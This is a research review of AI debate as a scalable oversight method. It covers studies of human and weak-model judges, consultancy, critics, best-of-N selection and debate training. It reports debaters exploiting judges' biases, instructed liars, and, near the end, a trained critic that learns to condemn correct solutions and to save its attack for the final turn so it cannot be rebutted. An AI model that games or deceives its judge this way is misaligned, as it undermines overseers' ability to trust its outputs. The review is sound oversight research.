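In the main study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested researching. The group with the list scored 73 percent and the group without it scored 74 percent. Both would have scored 75 percent if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. When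 GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39 percent of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that the AI must be correct.

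A search that finds nothing wrong with an answer is some evidence that the answer is right, so becoming more confident isn't always a mistake. Suppose someone is 75 percent confident in an answer, and a search would expose 40 percent of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, their confidence should rise to 83 percent. But confidence in the exposed answers should drop to zero, so average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75 to 50 percent. People who weigh evidence correctly lose confidence in wrong answers on average, but these participants gained confidence in them. This supports the diagnosis of bias, although the result rests on only 12 wrong answers.

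Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple aids they tested, and neither of their experiments included a debate of several turns. They knew of no published test in which a protocol had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a frontier model. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-wrote, examines less restricted debates.

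### Judges who start with a false belief

People may also have made up their minds before any AI speaks. Rahman and colleagues grouped judges of controversial claims by whether their beliefs were mainstream or sceptical, and concluded that debate helps people assess such claims. Carro and colleagues built on this design but had each person judge only one exchange, so that one debate could not influence their verdict on another.

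The study involved 507 people and ten little-known developments in science and technology, with no hidden text. About half the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, for instance about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, and the judge chose again.

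Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy. Only the rise was statistically significant, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. The two groups ended nine points apart, but judging by the percentages, they had only about 90 and 80 people, so that gap could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that debate corrects mistaken judgments than that it works better than consultancy.

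Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts in a vote that gave confident judges more weight. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. Judges' confidence was generally a useful sign of accuracy, and those who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75 percent of the time.

A debater can also exploit the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge a debate about the culprit in a detective story they had not read. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a rhetorical device: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to early information. These devices moved verdicts towards the side that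 used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single device. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the devices might work less well without this filter.

Using a device helped a debater more than being right did. Judges identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, or about 52 percent overall. Defending the truth instead of a falsehood therefore raised a debater's chance of winning from about 48 to 52 percent. These were hard cases, because the innocent suspect in each debate was the one whom readers of the story had most often blamed. The value of c + p − 1 was only about 0.04, so with w = l = 1, honesty would be the better strategy only if an honest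 case took less than 0.08 more effort than a false one.

Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between 63 and 41 percent as an effect of speaking order, but it could also come from differences between the stories. They used only four mystery stories, and the truthful side spoke first in two and second in the other two. If the two in which it spoke first were easier, the same gap would appear. Swapping the speaking order within each story, as Kovařík and Carey propose, would separate the two explanations.

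### Why the results differ

The table sets out how the experiments differed. Their questions were not equally hard, so the accuracies in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Study | Debaters | What judges lacked | Evidence judges could check | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | The story | Verified quotes | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
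| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary experiment | GPT-3.5, one turn | Specialist knowledge | None | 73% | 69%, conversation only |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Specialist knowledge | None | 58% | 49%, consultancy |
| Liu and colleagues | AI models | The story | None | About 52% | No consultancy |

Debate worked best when the judges lacked only facts and could check the ones that mattered. A judge needs no expertise to see that a quotation contradicts a debater's claim. Liu's judges also lacked only facts, but they had to rely on the debaters' accounts of the story. Those who explained their verdict with physical evidence rather than a suspect's motive or opportunity were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others who gave reasons. None of these experiments varied only the quotes, so the importance of quotes is a plausible inference from comparing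 studies.

A superhuman AI would know more facts than the judge, and it might also reason in ways the judge can't follow. In that case, seeing the decisive evidence may not be enough for the judge to decide correctly. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes an attempt at New York University to create this kind of gap. Five people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a short program would produce. They questioned either one AI model or two opposing ones, and could also search the web.

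The researchers abandoned the project after two pilots, mainly because the models argued so badly for wrong answers. One program counted the sentences that begin with "I" in the text "Hello world", so the right answer was 0. The consultant assigned to defend the answer 1 appealed to the program's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, which made the judge suspicious. Another consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. On harder problems, the models defending the right answer also made too many mistakes. Some judges needed little help, and one worked through the computation alone.

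The researchers don't count this result against debate, because the judges did so well with a single consultant that the experiment didn't create the problem debate is meant to solve. This may also explain why Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate with GPT-4, since an opponent adds little when a dishonest expert arguing alone can't fool the judge. Testing a skill gap properly requires an AI that can convince people of false answers in a subject they don't understand.

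## Does debate help a weaker model judge a stronger one?

A weaker AI model can stand in for the human judge. Researchers can then choose a judge that fails on problems the debaters can solve, which creates the skill gap that the New York University team failed to create with people. They can also run thousands of debates cheaply. However, a weak model may make different mistakes from a person, so success with AI judges doesn't guarantee success with human ones.

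### When nothing is hidden from the judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reports the first broad test. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and the consultant, and four models judged, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The test had nine tasks, each with 128 two-choice questions. In three tasks, the judge could not read an article available to the debaters and consultant, much as in the story experiments with people. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, everyone had the same information, so the debaters' only advantage was ability. The ninth task used images.

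Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three types of task. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues think makes consultancy easy to beat. It is harder to beat a judge who answers alone. When the article was hidden, debate did so for every judge except Gemma 7B, although letting the judge read the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, the result depended on the judge:

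| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as able as the debaters, so there was no difference in ability for debate to make up. The two judges in between are the best guide to scalable oversight, and they gained little or nothing. Three turns of debate helped no more than one, and having the debaters pick the most persuasive of four candidate arguments made no substantial difference. Debate may have helped so little because developers train and select models for answering questions directly, which makes judging a debate an unfamiliar task.

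Debate looked better when the researchers considered only the answers that the stronger model would have chosen itself. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, that model chose correctly 84 percent of the time. In consultancy, judges found its wrong choices about as convincing as its right ones. In debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices, which raised p, the chance of catching a false claim. They also rejected somewhat more of the right ones, which lowered c, the chance of accepting a true one.

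### One solution and one critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models and gave the second debater a choice. Their protocol runs as follows:

1. The stronger model, as proposer, writes its own solution to a problem.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the solution, agrees or disagrees with it, and gives its reasons.
3. Both may write rebuttals.
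4. A weaker model decides whether the solution is right.

They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues later added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The table gives debate's gain in *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of c and p. A judge who approves everything scores 50 percent on this measure, however often the proposer is right. The last two columns show what a single critique adds without rebuttals or further defence. They use macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones.

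| Task | Debaters / judge | Gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Solution only | Solution and one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) | 0.789 | 0.773 |
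| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The gain came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the published figures imply that the rate of rejecting wrong solutions, p, rose from about 0.38 after consultancy to 0.67 after debate, while the rate of accepting correct ones, c, stayed at about 0.95. With w = l = 1, honesty would be the better strategy after consultancy if the extra cost of an honest solution over a false one were below about 0.67. After debate, the limit would be about 1.25.

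This result depends partly on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions made the same judge better at judging consultancy and cut debate's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points of macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable. They also tried adding a second independent consultant, in case debate was only benefiting from extra computation, but this did not close the gap on code.

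On mathematics, consultancy made judges worse. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer had defended it, and 0.746 after a full debate. Debate's gain of 5.8 points over consultancy therefore came from avoiding the harm of a one-sided defence, since the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The larger Qwen pair did gain from the critique, but by less than on code.

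Rebuttals did not help the judge. For the three pairs that gained on code or logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A solution followed by one critique is a debate of only two statements, so these experiments provide little evidence about the long exchanges that the PSPACE theorem relies on. The models also had no training in debate, and such training might make rebuttals more useful.

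### What the critic knows and what the judge does with it

A critic can help only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just better at solving the problems. On code, the larger Qwen model solved 74 percent of problems and its judge solved 65 percent, while the two gpt-oss models solved 68 and 59 percent. The gaps are almost the same, but only the Qwen judge benefited. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying solutions than its judge was alone, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was less than one point better than its judge.

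The judge also has to use the criticism to check the solution. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked something out for itself. In debate, judges in the three successful pairs did so in 91 to 100 percent of these verdicts. The gpt-oss judge's rate on code fell from 82 percent in consultancy to 31 percent in debate, and the smaller Qwen judge's fell from 67 to 53 percent. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it.

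Elasky and colleagues say a critic has a *usable advantage* when it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can check it. They propose testing for both conditions before relying on debate. Their account is a hypothesis based on only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. Measuring how well a critic classifies solutions also requires problems with known answers.

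Even the successful judges often deferred to the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall, its share of correct verdicts on a given kind of solution, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall also fell in the other two pairs tested this way, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that judges in successful pairs nearly always checked.

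Part of the explanation may be that the review covered only correct verdicts, so it doesn't show how the judges behaved when a mistaken critic misled them. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems, where any judge would do worse. "Rubber stamping" is too strong a term, because a judge that always followed the critic would have scored 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. The Qwen judge overruled a mistaken critic almost half the time.

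A judge that defers to the critic does little damage if the critic is honest and usually right. In adversarial debate, however, one side may gain by misleading the judge, and the judge has to notice. One commenter pointed out that every judge came from the same model family as its debaters, so the judge might overlook the same errors as the critic. Elasky and colleagues thought this was likely and planned to test judges with debaters from other families.

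### Is a critic who can agree still an opponent?

Another commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an opponent. The commenter saw the protocol as just a grader with some extra structure, and argued that scalable oversight needs to work when the AIs are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their protocol is not adversarial. They plan to train models on both it and zero-sum debate. Under their proposed rewards, the proposer and critic compete when they disagree, get nothing when they agree on a right answer, and are both penalised when they agree on a wrong one.

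The last rule is the hardest to apply without known answers, because the judge would have to find an error that both stronger models had missed or withheld. An earlier experiment suggests debate may not help here. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In a version with two proposers, reading the debate changed 21 percent of the judge's verdicts, compared with 4.6 percent for reading two consultants. About three quarters of the changes after debate were for the worse. Judges found it particularly hard to notice when both AIs were wrong. The researchers dropped the two-proposer version because rewarding each debater only for its own answer gave neither an incentive to examine the other's.

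The same commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favours debate. If half the solutions are right, a judge that approves half of all solutions at random scores 0.50, while one that approves 90 percent at random scores only about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so debate could score higher without giving the judge any useful information.

Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy has the opposite problem, because a judge who approved everything Claude Opus 4.6 proposed would be right about 61 percent of the time. They calculated the score of a judge that approved solutions at random, at the same rate as the larger Qwen judge did on code. The difference in approval rates explained only about one point of debate's 14-point lead in macro-F1. They also used balanced accuracy and Youden's J, on which random judges score the same however often they approve. Youden's J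 equals c + p − 1, the quantity that determines whether honesty can be advantageous. Debate's advantage remained statistically significant in all five cases where they had reported one.

The reply answers the commenter's objection for code and logic, where the two measures give similar gains, but the objection has merit for mathematics. For the larger Qwen pair, debate's lead in mathematics is 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 6.3 in balanced accuracy, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the choice of measure.

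All these tasks have a single right answer that a program or an answer key can confirm. There is little evidence from less structured work. In a test described in a November 2026 research note, debate was only slightly better than a lone judge at reviewing research code.

### A few checks can mislead the judge

A small experiment from 2026 found that giving the judge a little access to a reliable source of facts can do harm, even though it should help the judge check the debaters' claims. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about invented countries, such as whether a trade blockade had strengthened or weakened one of them. The debaters could read a page-long description of the invented world, but the judge could only ask another model a few yes-or-no questions about it.

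| Questions allowed | Liar's wins, 70-billion-parameter judge | Liar's wins, 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The larger judge mostly erred by misreading the answer to a badly worded question. In one debate, it asked whether the text stated that a government body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the body had paid but did not mention a dispute, so the answer was no. The judge then counted this answer against the honest debater. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and wrongly concluded that the liar's whole case was sound.

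With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the harm came from having too few checks or choosing them badly. The experiment is a poor guide to how often this harm would occur with a more skilful liar. Even with no access to the facts, the larger judge was right 98 percent of the time, which suggests that the false answers were not very convincing. The experiment does show why cross-examination has the opponent choose what the judge checks, since an honest opponent would pick a statement the case depends on.

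### Judges of different strengths

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges the debates from their human study, on little-known developments in science and technology. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not change significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, about the same as guessing. The larger judges already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve, while Gemma apparently couldn't distinguish right arguments from wrong ones.

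The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold the false beliefs that some of the people had started with. Debate rarely corrected these judges. The largest improvement, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, was from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. But a model told what to believe may just be following instructions, so this is weak evidence about how it would handle its own mistakes.

Having several AI judges discuss their verdicts helped only when the judges were different models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8 percent of the time and a wrong answer 17.7 percent. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, they gave up right answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent, and accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Majority pressure can therefore push judges toward the right answer or away from it, depending on whether they share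 the same errors.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that weak judges shouldn't have to settle disputes between stronger models. They collected 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In their alternative to debate, each model reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step causing the disagreement, and may then change its answer. Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method, 57.0 percent after reading arguments from two independent consultants and 49.2 percent after a debate, averaged over two weak judges and two pairs of strong models. Picking one of the two models at random would give 50 percent.

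The method leaves the judge almost nothing to decide. The two models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time. The result therefore measures how well two cooperative models settle a dispute, and Jiang and colleagues assume that neither is trying to deceive. The debate results are more informative about oversight. When the researchers tried stronger judges with one of the expert pairs, debate did about three points better than their own method, probably because those judges could follow the arguments well enough to use them.

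### What happens as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well oversight works as the overseer falls further behind the model it oversees. They treated debate as a contest between the debaters and the judge, who wins by picking the right answer. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers.

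On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This would happen if extra ability helped honest and dishonest debaters equally. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, while on a fourth neither the judge rating nor the debater rating changed much with capability. Each dataset supplied only 20 questions.

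Engels and colleagues also considered overseeing a much stronger model in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With the best number of stages, they estimate that debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time when the final model is 400 points above the first judge. They estimate that the three other kinds of oversight, such as finding a backdoor hidden in a program, would succeed 9 to 14 percent of the time.

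Debate's lead over the other three games is misleading, because a judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. At an accuracy of 51.7 percent, c + p − 1 is only about 0.03, so honesty has almost no advantage. The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

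## Do debaters trained to win become more truthful?

A test with fixed debaters shows how well a judge evaluates the arguments those debaters make. Training changes the arguments, so a protocol is useful for training only if its rewards still favour truthful arguments after the debaters have adapted to the judge.

In one respect, training requires less of the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 30 percent of right solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, and four in five solutions are right. The judge's verdict is then wrong 58 percent of the time. But a right solution is three times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one, so a model that tries each problem many times will learn to favour its right solutions. In the condition for honesty to be the better strategy, c is 0.3 and p is 0.9, so c + p − 1 is 0.2. The best test of a training protocol is therefore how often the claimant's answers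 are right afterwards, and the judge's accuracy is only indirect evidence of that.

### Measuring what a protocol pays for the truth

The measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use to compare protocols is the *agent score difference* (ASD). They tell a model to argue for the true answer and record the probability, p_T, that the judge then gives to that answer. In a separate run, the model argues for a false answer, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives to the false one. Then

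**ASD = log p_T − log p_F**

For example, if p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate exchanges, so they need not add up to 1. They do add up to 1 when identical debaters speak at the same time, because the judge reads the same exchange whichever debater counts as the agent. The ASD then measures the same thing as the judge's accuracy.

If the agent's reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability, honesty is the better strategy when the ASD is greater than k_h − k_d, the extra effort of making an honest case. But the ASD depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.08 and 0.06 also give an ASD of 0.29, even though the judge would hardly ever accept either claim.

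In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replace the logarithms with a squared-error score, which avoids infinite penalties. Their formula then expands to 2(p_T − p_F). If the judge's stated probabilities match how often it accepts claims, p_T is c and p_F is 1 − p, so the formula equals 2(c + p − 1), which is the left side of the incentive condition when w = l = 1.

A test of the measure used 100 school word problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a calculator available only to the agents. Debate had the highest score. A judge that read a single argument for one side rewarded truth no more than a judge that saw no arguments. Consultancy, where the judge could also question the agent, scored lower than either, apparently because the conversation gave the agent more chances to mislead. Extra turns of debate made no significant difference.

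The agents in this test lied only because they were instructed to. The ASD therefore measures the incentive at the start of training, and a model trained for a long time to win may find better lies than one instructed to lie.

### Debaters who have to defend an assigned side

The first researchers to train debaters assigned each one an answer to defend. Ansh Radhakrishnan reported an early attempt in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story hidden from the judge, without seeing the other's argument. The copy the judge preferred earned a reward equal to the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the other lost the same amount. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers.

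Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that received the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. The rise came from training the judge, even though the debaters also became better at winning, because Radhakrishnan averaged each accuracy over debaters from different stages of training. Stronger debaters did not clearly make any given judge more accurate, and the judge did much worse when the dishonest debater was stronger.

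Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find that training the debaters made the judge more accurate. Their debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, again arguing about hidden stories. At each turn, the program generated two speeches and simulated the rest of the debate from each. The model then learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The debaters' training did not use the right answers.

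Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4 Turbo on people's verdicts, then kept it fixed as the judge. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat.

The fully trained debaters won an estimated 67 percent of debates against an average opponent from across the stages of training, compared with 31 percent for the model they started from. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, which raises c + p − 1 by 0.08. Consultants that received similar training won the judge over about half the time, up from 36 percent, but the judge became no more accurate with them. Khan and colleagues had seen a similar contrast when they made models more persuasive without training them.

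Arnesen and colleagues also tried two stronger forms of consultancy to find out which part of a debate helps the judge. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side, right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
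| Debate | Both sides, each replying to the other | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Replies added little, and one-turn debates, which contain no replies, were as useful to the judge as two-turn debates. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the opponent's main task is to expose errors in the claimant's case.

Having an opponent did affect what the models learned. The trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the model they started from. The consultants quoted less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98 percent of the text they quoted in their second speeches was repeated from their first. Arnesen and colleagues then had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. It ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for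 consultants was only 0.51, so the consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

Quoting more is especially helpful when the judge can't read the story, so the gain may not carry over to tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. The experiments can show that better debaters help a judge, but not whether training to win makes a model more truthful, because sides were assigned and half the debaters had to defend a falsehood.

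### Keeping the best of many attempts

To find out whether a model learns to choose the truth, researchers have to let it choose its own answer. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) does this without training anything. The group generates many attempts and keeps the ones that training would have rewarded:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
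3. After each exchange, a weaker model gives the probability that the solution is right.
4. To imitate a trained critic, a program draws ten critiques of a solution at random and keeps the one that lowers this probability the most.
5. To imitate a trained proposer, it draws ten solutions and keeps the one with the highest probability after the critic's attack.

Suppose a pool contains N attempts, ranked from worst (1) to best (N). If the program draws n of them with replacement and keeps the best, it selects the attempt with rank r with probability

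**(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n**

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, the best attempt has a 2 percent chance of selection at n = 1, 18 percent at n = 10 and 33 percent at n = 20. Arcadia Alignment could therefore strengthen the proposer, the critic or the rebuttal separately by changing n, without generating new text. The method is expensive for deep debates. The longest version took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost around $500.

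Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the proposer and the critic, and the main judge was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered in a single word. The test used 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and Lean proofs, most of which Sonnet solved less than 60 percent of the time. Keeping the best of ten typically raised the proposer's accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points.

The exceptions show a judge being exploited. On programming problems with no critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the grid puzzles, selecting for the judge's approval without a critic gained about 20 points, and debate gained more. Giving the proposer an equally large thinking budget worked less well than debate on both tasks. On the Lean proofs, a critic reduced the exploitation, but a rebuttal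 lowered accuracy, and extra thinking worked better than debate.

Strengthening the critic or the rebuttal made no significant difference to accuracy, though the estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit. An ordinary critic told never to concede did about as well as the best of ten. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly by working out an example on which a wrong program fails. On one problem that was too hard for even the best critic, selecting for stronger critiques lowered accuracy.

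One successful critique shows that selection rewards specific, confident objections, which are often but not always correct. The program was supposed to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, a weak critique gave an average of 6, which agreed with the program's formula, and the judge remained 59 percent confident in the program. A strong critique gave an average of 4 and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. The true average is 5 (one move to reach the first neighbour, then four on average to reach the other), so the program was wrong, but the figure that convinced the judge was also wrong.

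### Is it the contest that helps, or the averaging?

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post distinguishes two ways extra critiques could help. One is to pick the most damaging critique, and the other is to average the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which evens out the judge's random errors. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

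An image experiment from August 2026 supports the same conclusion. Unlike the six-pixel experiment, it also tested a single AI that chose the evidence alone. The judge was a small neural network that saw 4 of an image's 36 squares. In consultancy, one player named what the image showed and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of them. The players used search, and the experiment varied how hard they optimised, from picking squares at random to picking the best they could find.

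The first judge learned from random squares and was then kept fixed. As the consultant optimised harder, accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Accuracy with debate stayed roughly steady and ended 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than with the consultant. But the judge was almost as accurate without any players when its outputs were averaged over every possible choice of four squares. With equally strong players, debate beat this average by at most 2.9 points.

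Other judges were trained on the squares that the players chose, and with them consultancy did about as well as debate. On handwritten digits, when the judge could also see the claimant's answer, accuracy was 94.4 percent with a consultant and 94.1 percent with the best version of debate. The opponent had helped by protecting a judge whose habits could be exploited, and it added little once training had removed those habits.

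This probably makes averaging look better than it would elsewhere. A judge can learn a lot about an image from random squares, but random lines from a book rarely help answer a question about it. The players also couldn't explain anything, so the judge gained nothing from their reasoning. Even so, any claim that debate works because of the contest needs to be tested against a judge who has adapted to it and against a simple average.

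The experiment also tested what happens when both sides may give the same answer, as Irving and colleagues' original proposal allows. This rule is hard to avoid in practice, because nobody has a reliable way to decide whether two research plans are really different. But if the claimant's answer is strong, the opponent does best to copy it. The reward is then zero whatever happens next, so neither side has any reason to reveal useful evidence. When the opponent named its answer before the squares appeared and the judge saw neither answer, the judge identified only 58 percent of digits, slightly fewer than with random squares.

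The judge's accuracy rose to 88 percent when the opponent named its answer after all the evidence was visible, but the accuracy of the claimant's answers fell from 94 to 88 percent. When the judge could see the answers, accuracy was about 94 percent under both rules, so the order mattered mainly because the judge had to work out the answer from the evidence alone.

What the judge learns to predict matters more. One version trained the judge to predict only whether the claimant's answer was correct, rather than which digit the image showed. The judge's training error fell steadily, but in 10 of 13 runs the claimants' answers ended up no better than guesses. When answers are this poor, a judge can predict well just by doubting every claim, so the claimant gains nothing by being right.

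### What long training can find that best-of-N can't

Keeping the best of n attempts makes a tactic at most n times as common. Training has no such limit, because each step builds on the last. Suppose the critic uses a misleading trick once in 100,000 critiques. If we keep the best of 20 critiques, the trick appears at most once in 5,000. If each training step makes the trick 10 percent more common, it appears in about one critique in seven after 100 steps.

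Best-of-N also selects separately for each question, while training changes the model's behaviour on all of them. In training, a phrase that impresses the judge on any subject would earn a reward repeatedly. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks, and regards success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training. It expects the direction of a trend to carry over to training better than its size, because earlier research on reward models found that reinforcement learning mostly follows the same curve as best-of-N, but goes further along it. It is unclear whether that holds for two competing players.

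A trick of this kind appeared in a real training run. In *Research update: RL on debate games* (2026), Lennie Wells and Joan Velja trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. A 100-step run cost about $250, half the price of one question in Arcadia Alignment's deepest debates, because the models were much cheaper to run.

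The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. It ended higher than in a comparison run that rewarded the judge's approval without a critic, but lower than in one that used the known answers. When the judge was instead a copy of the debaters' model, the runs barely differed, because that judge could already distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution, including correct ones. It attacked them in harsh, general terms, for instance as falling short of a complete proof, and the weak judge increasingly believed it. In the version with two turns each, the critic often first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected so many correct solutions.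 The stronger judge deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly.

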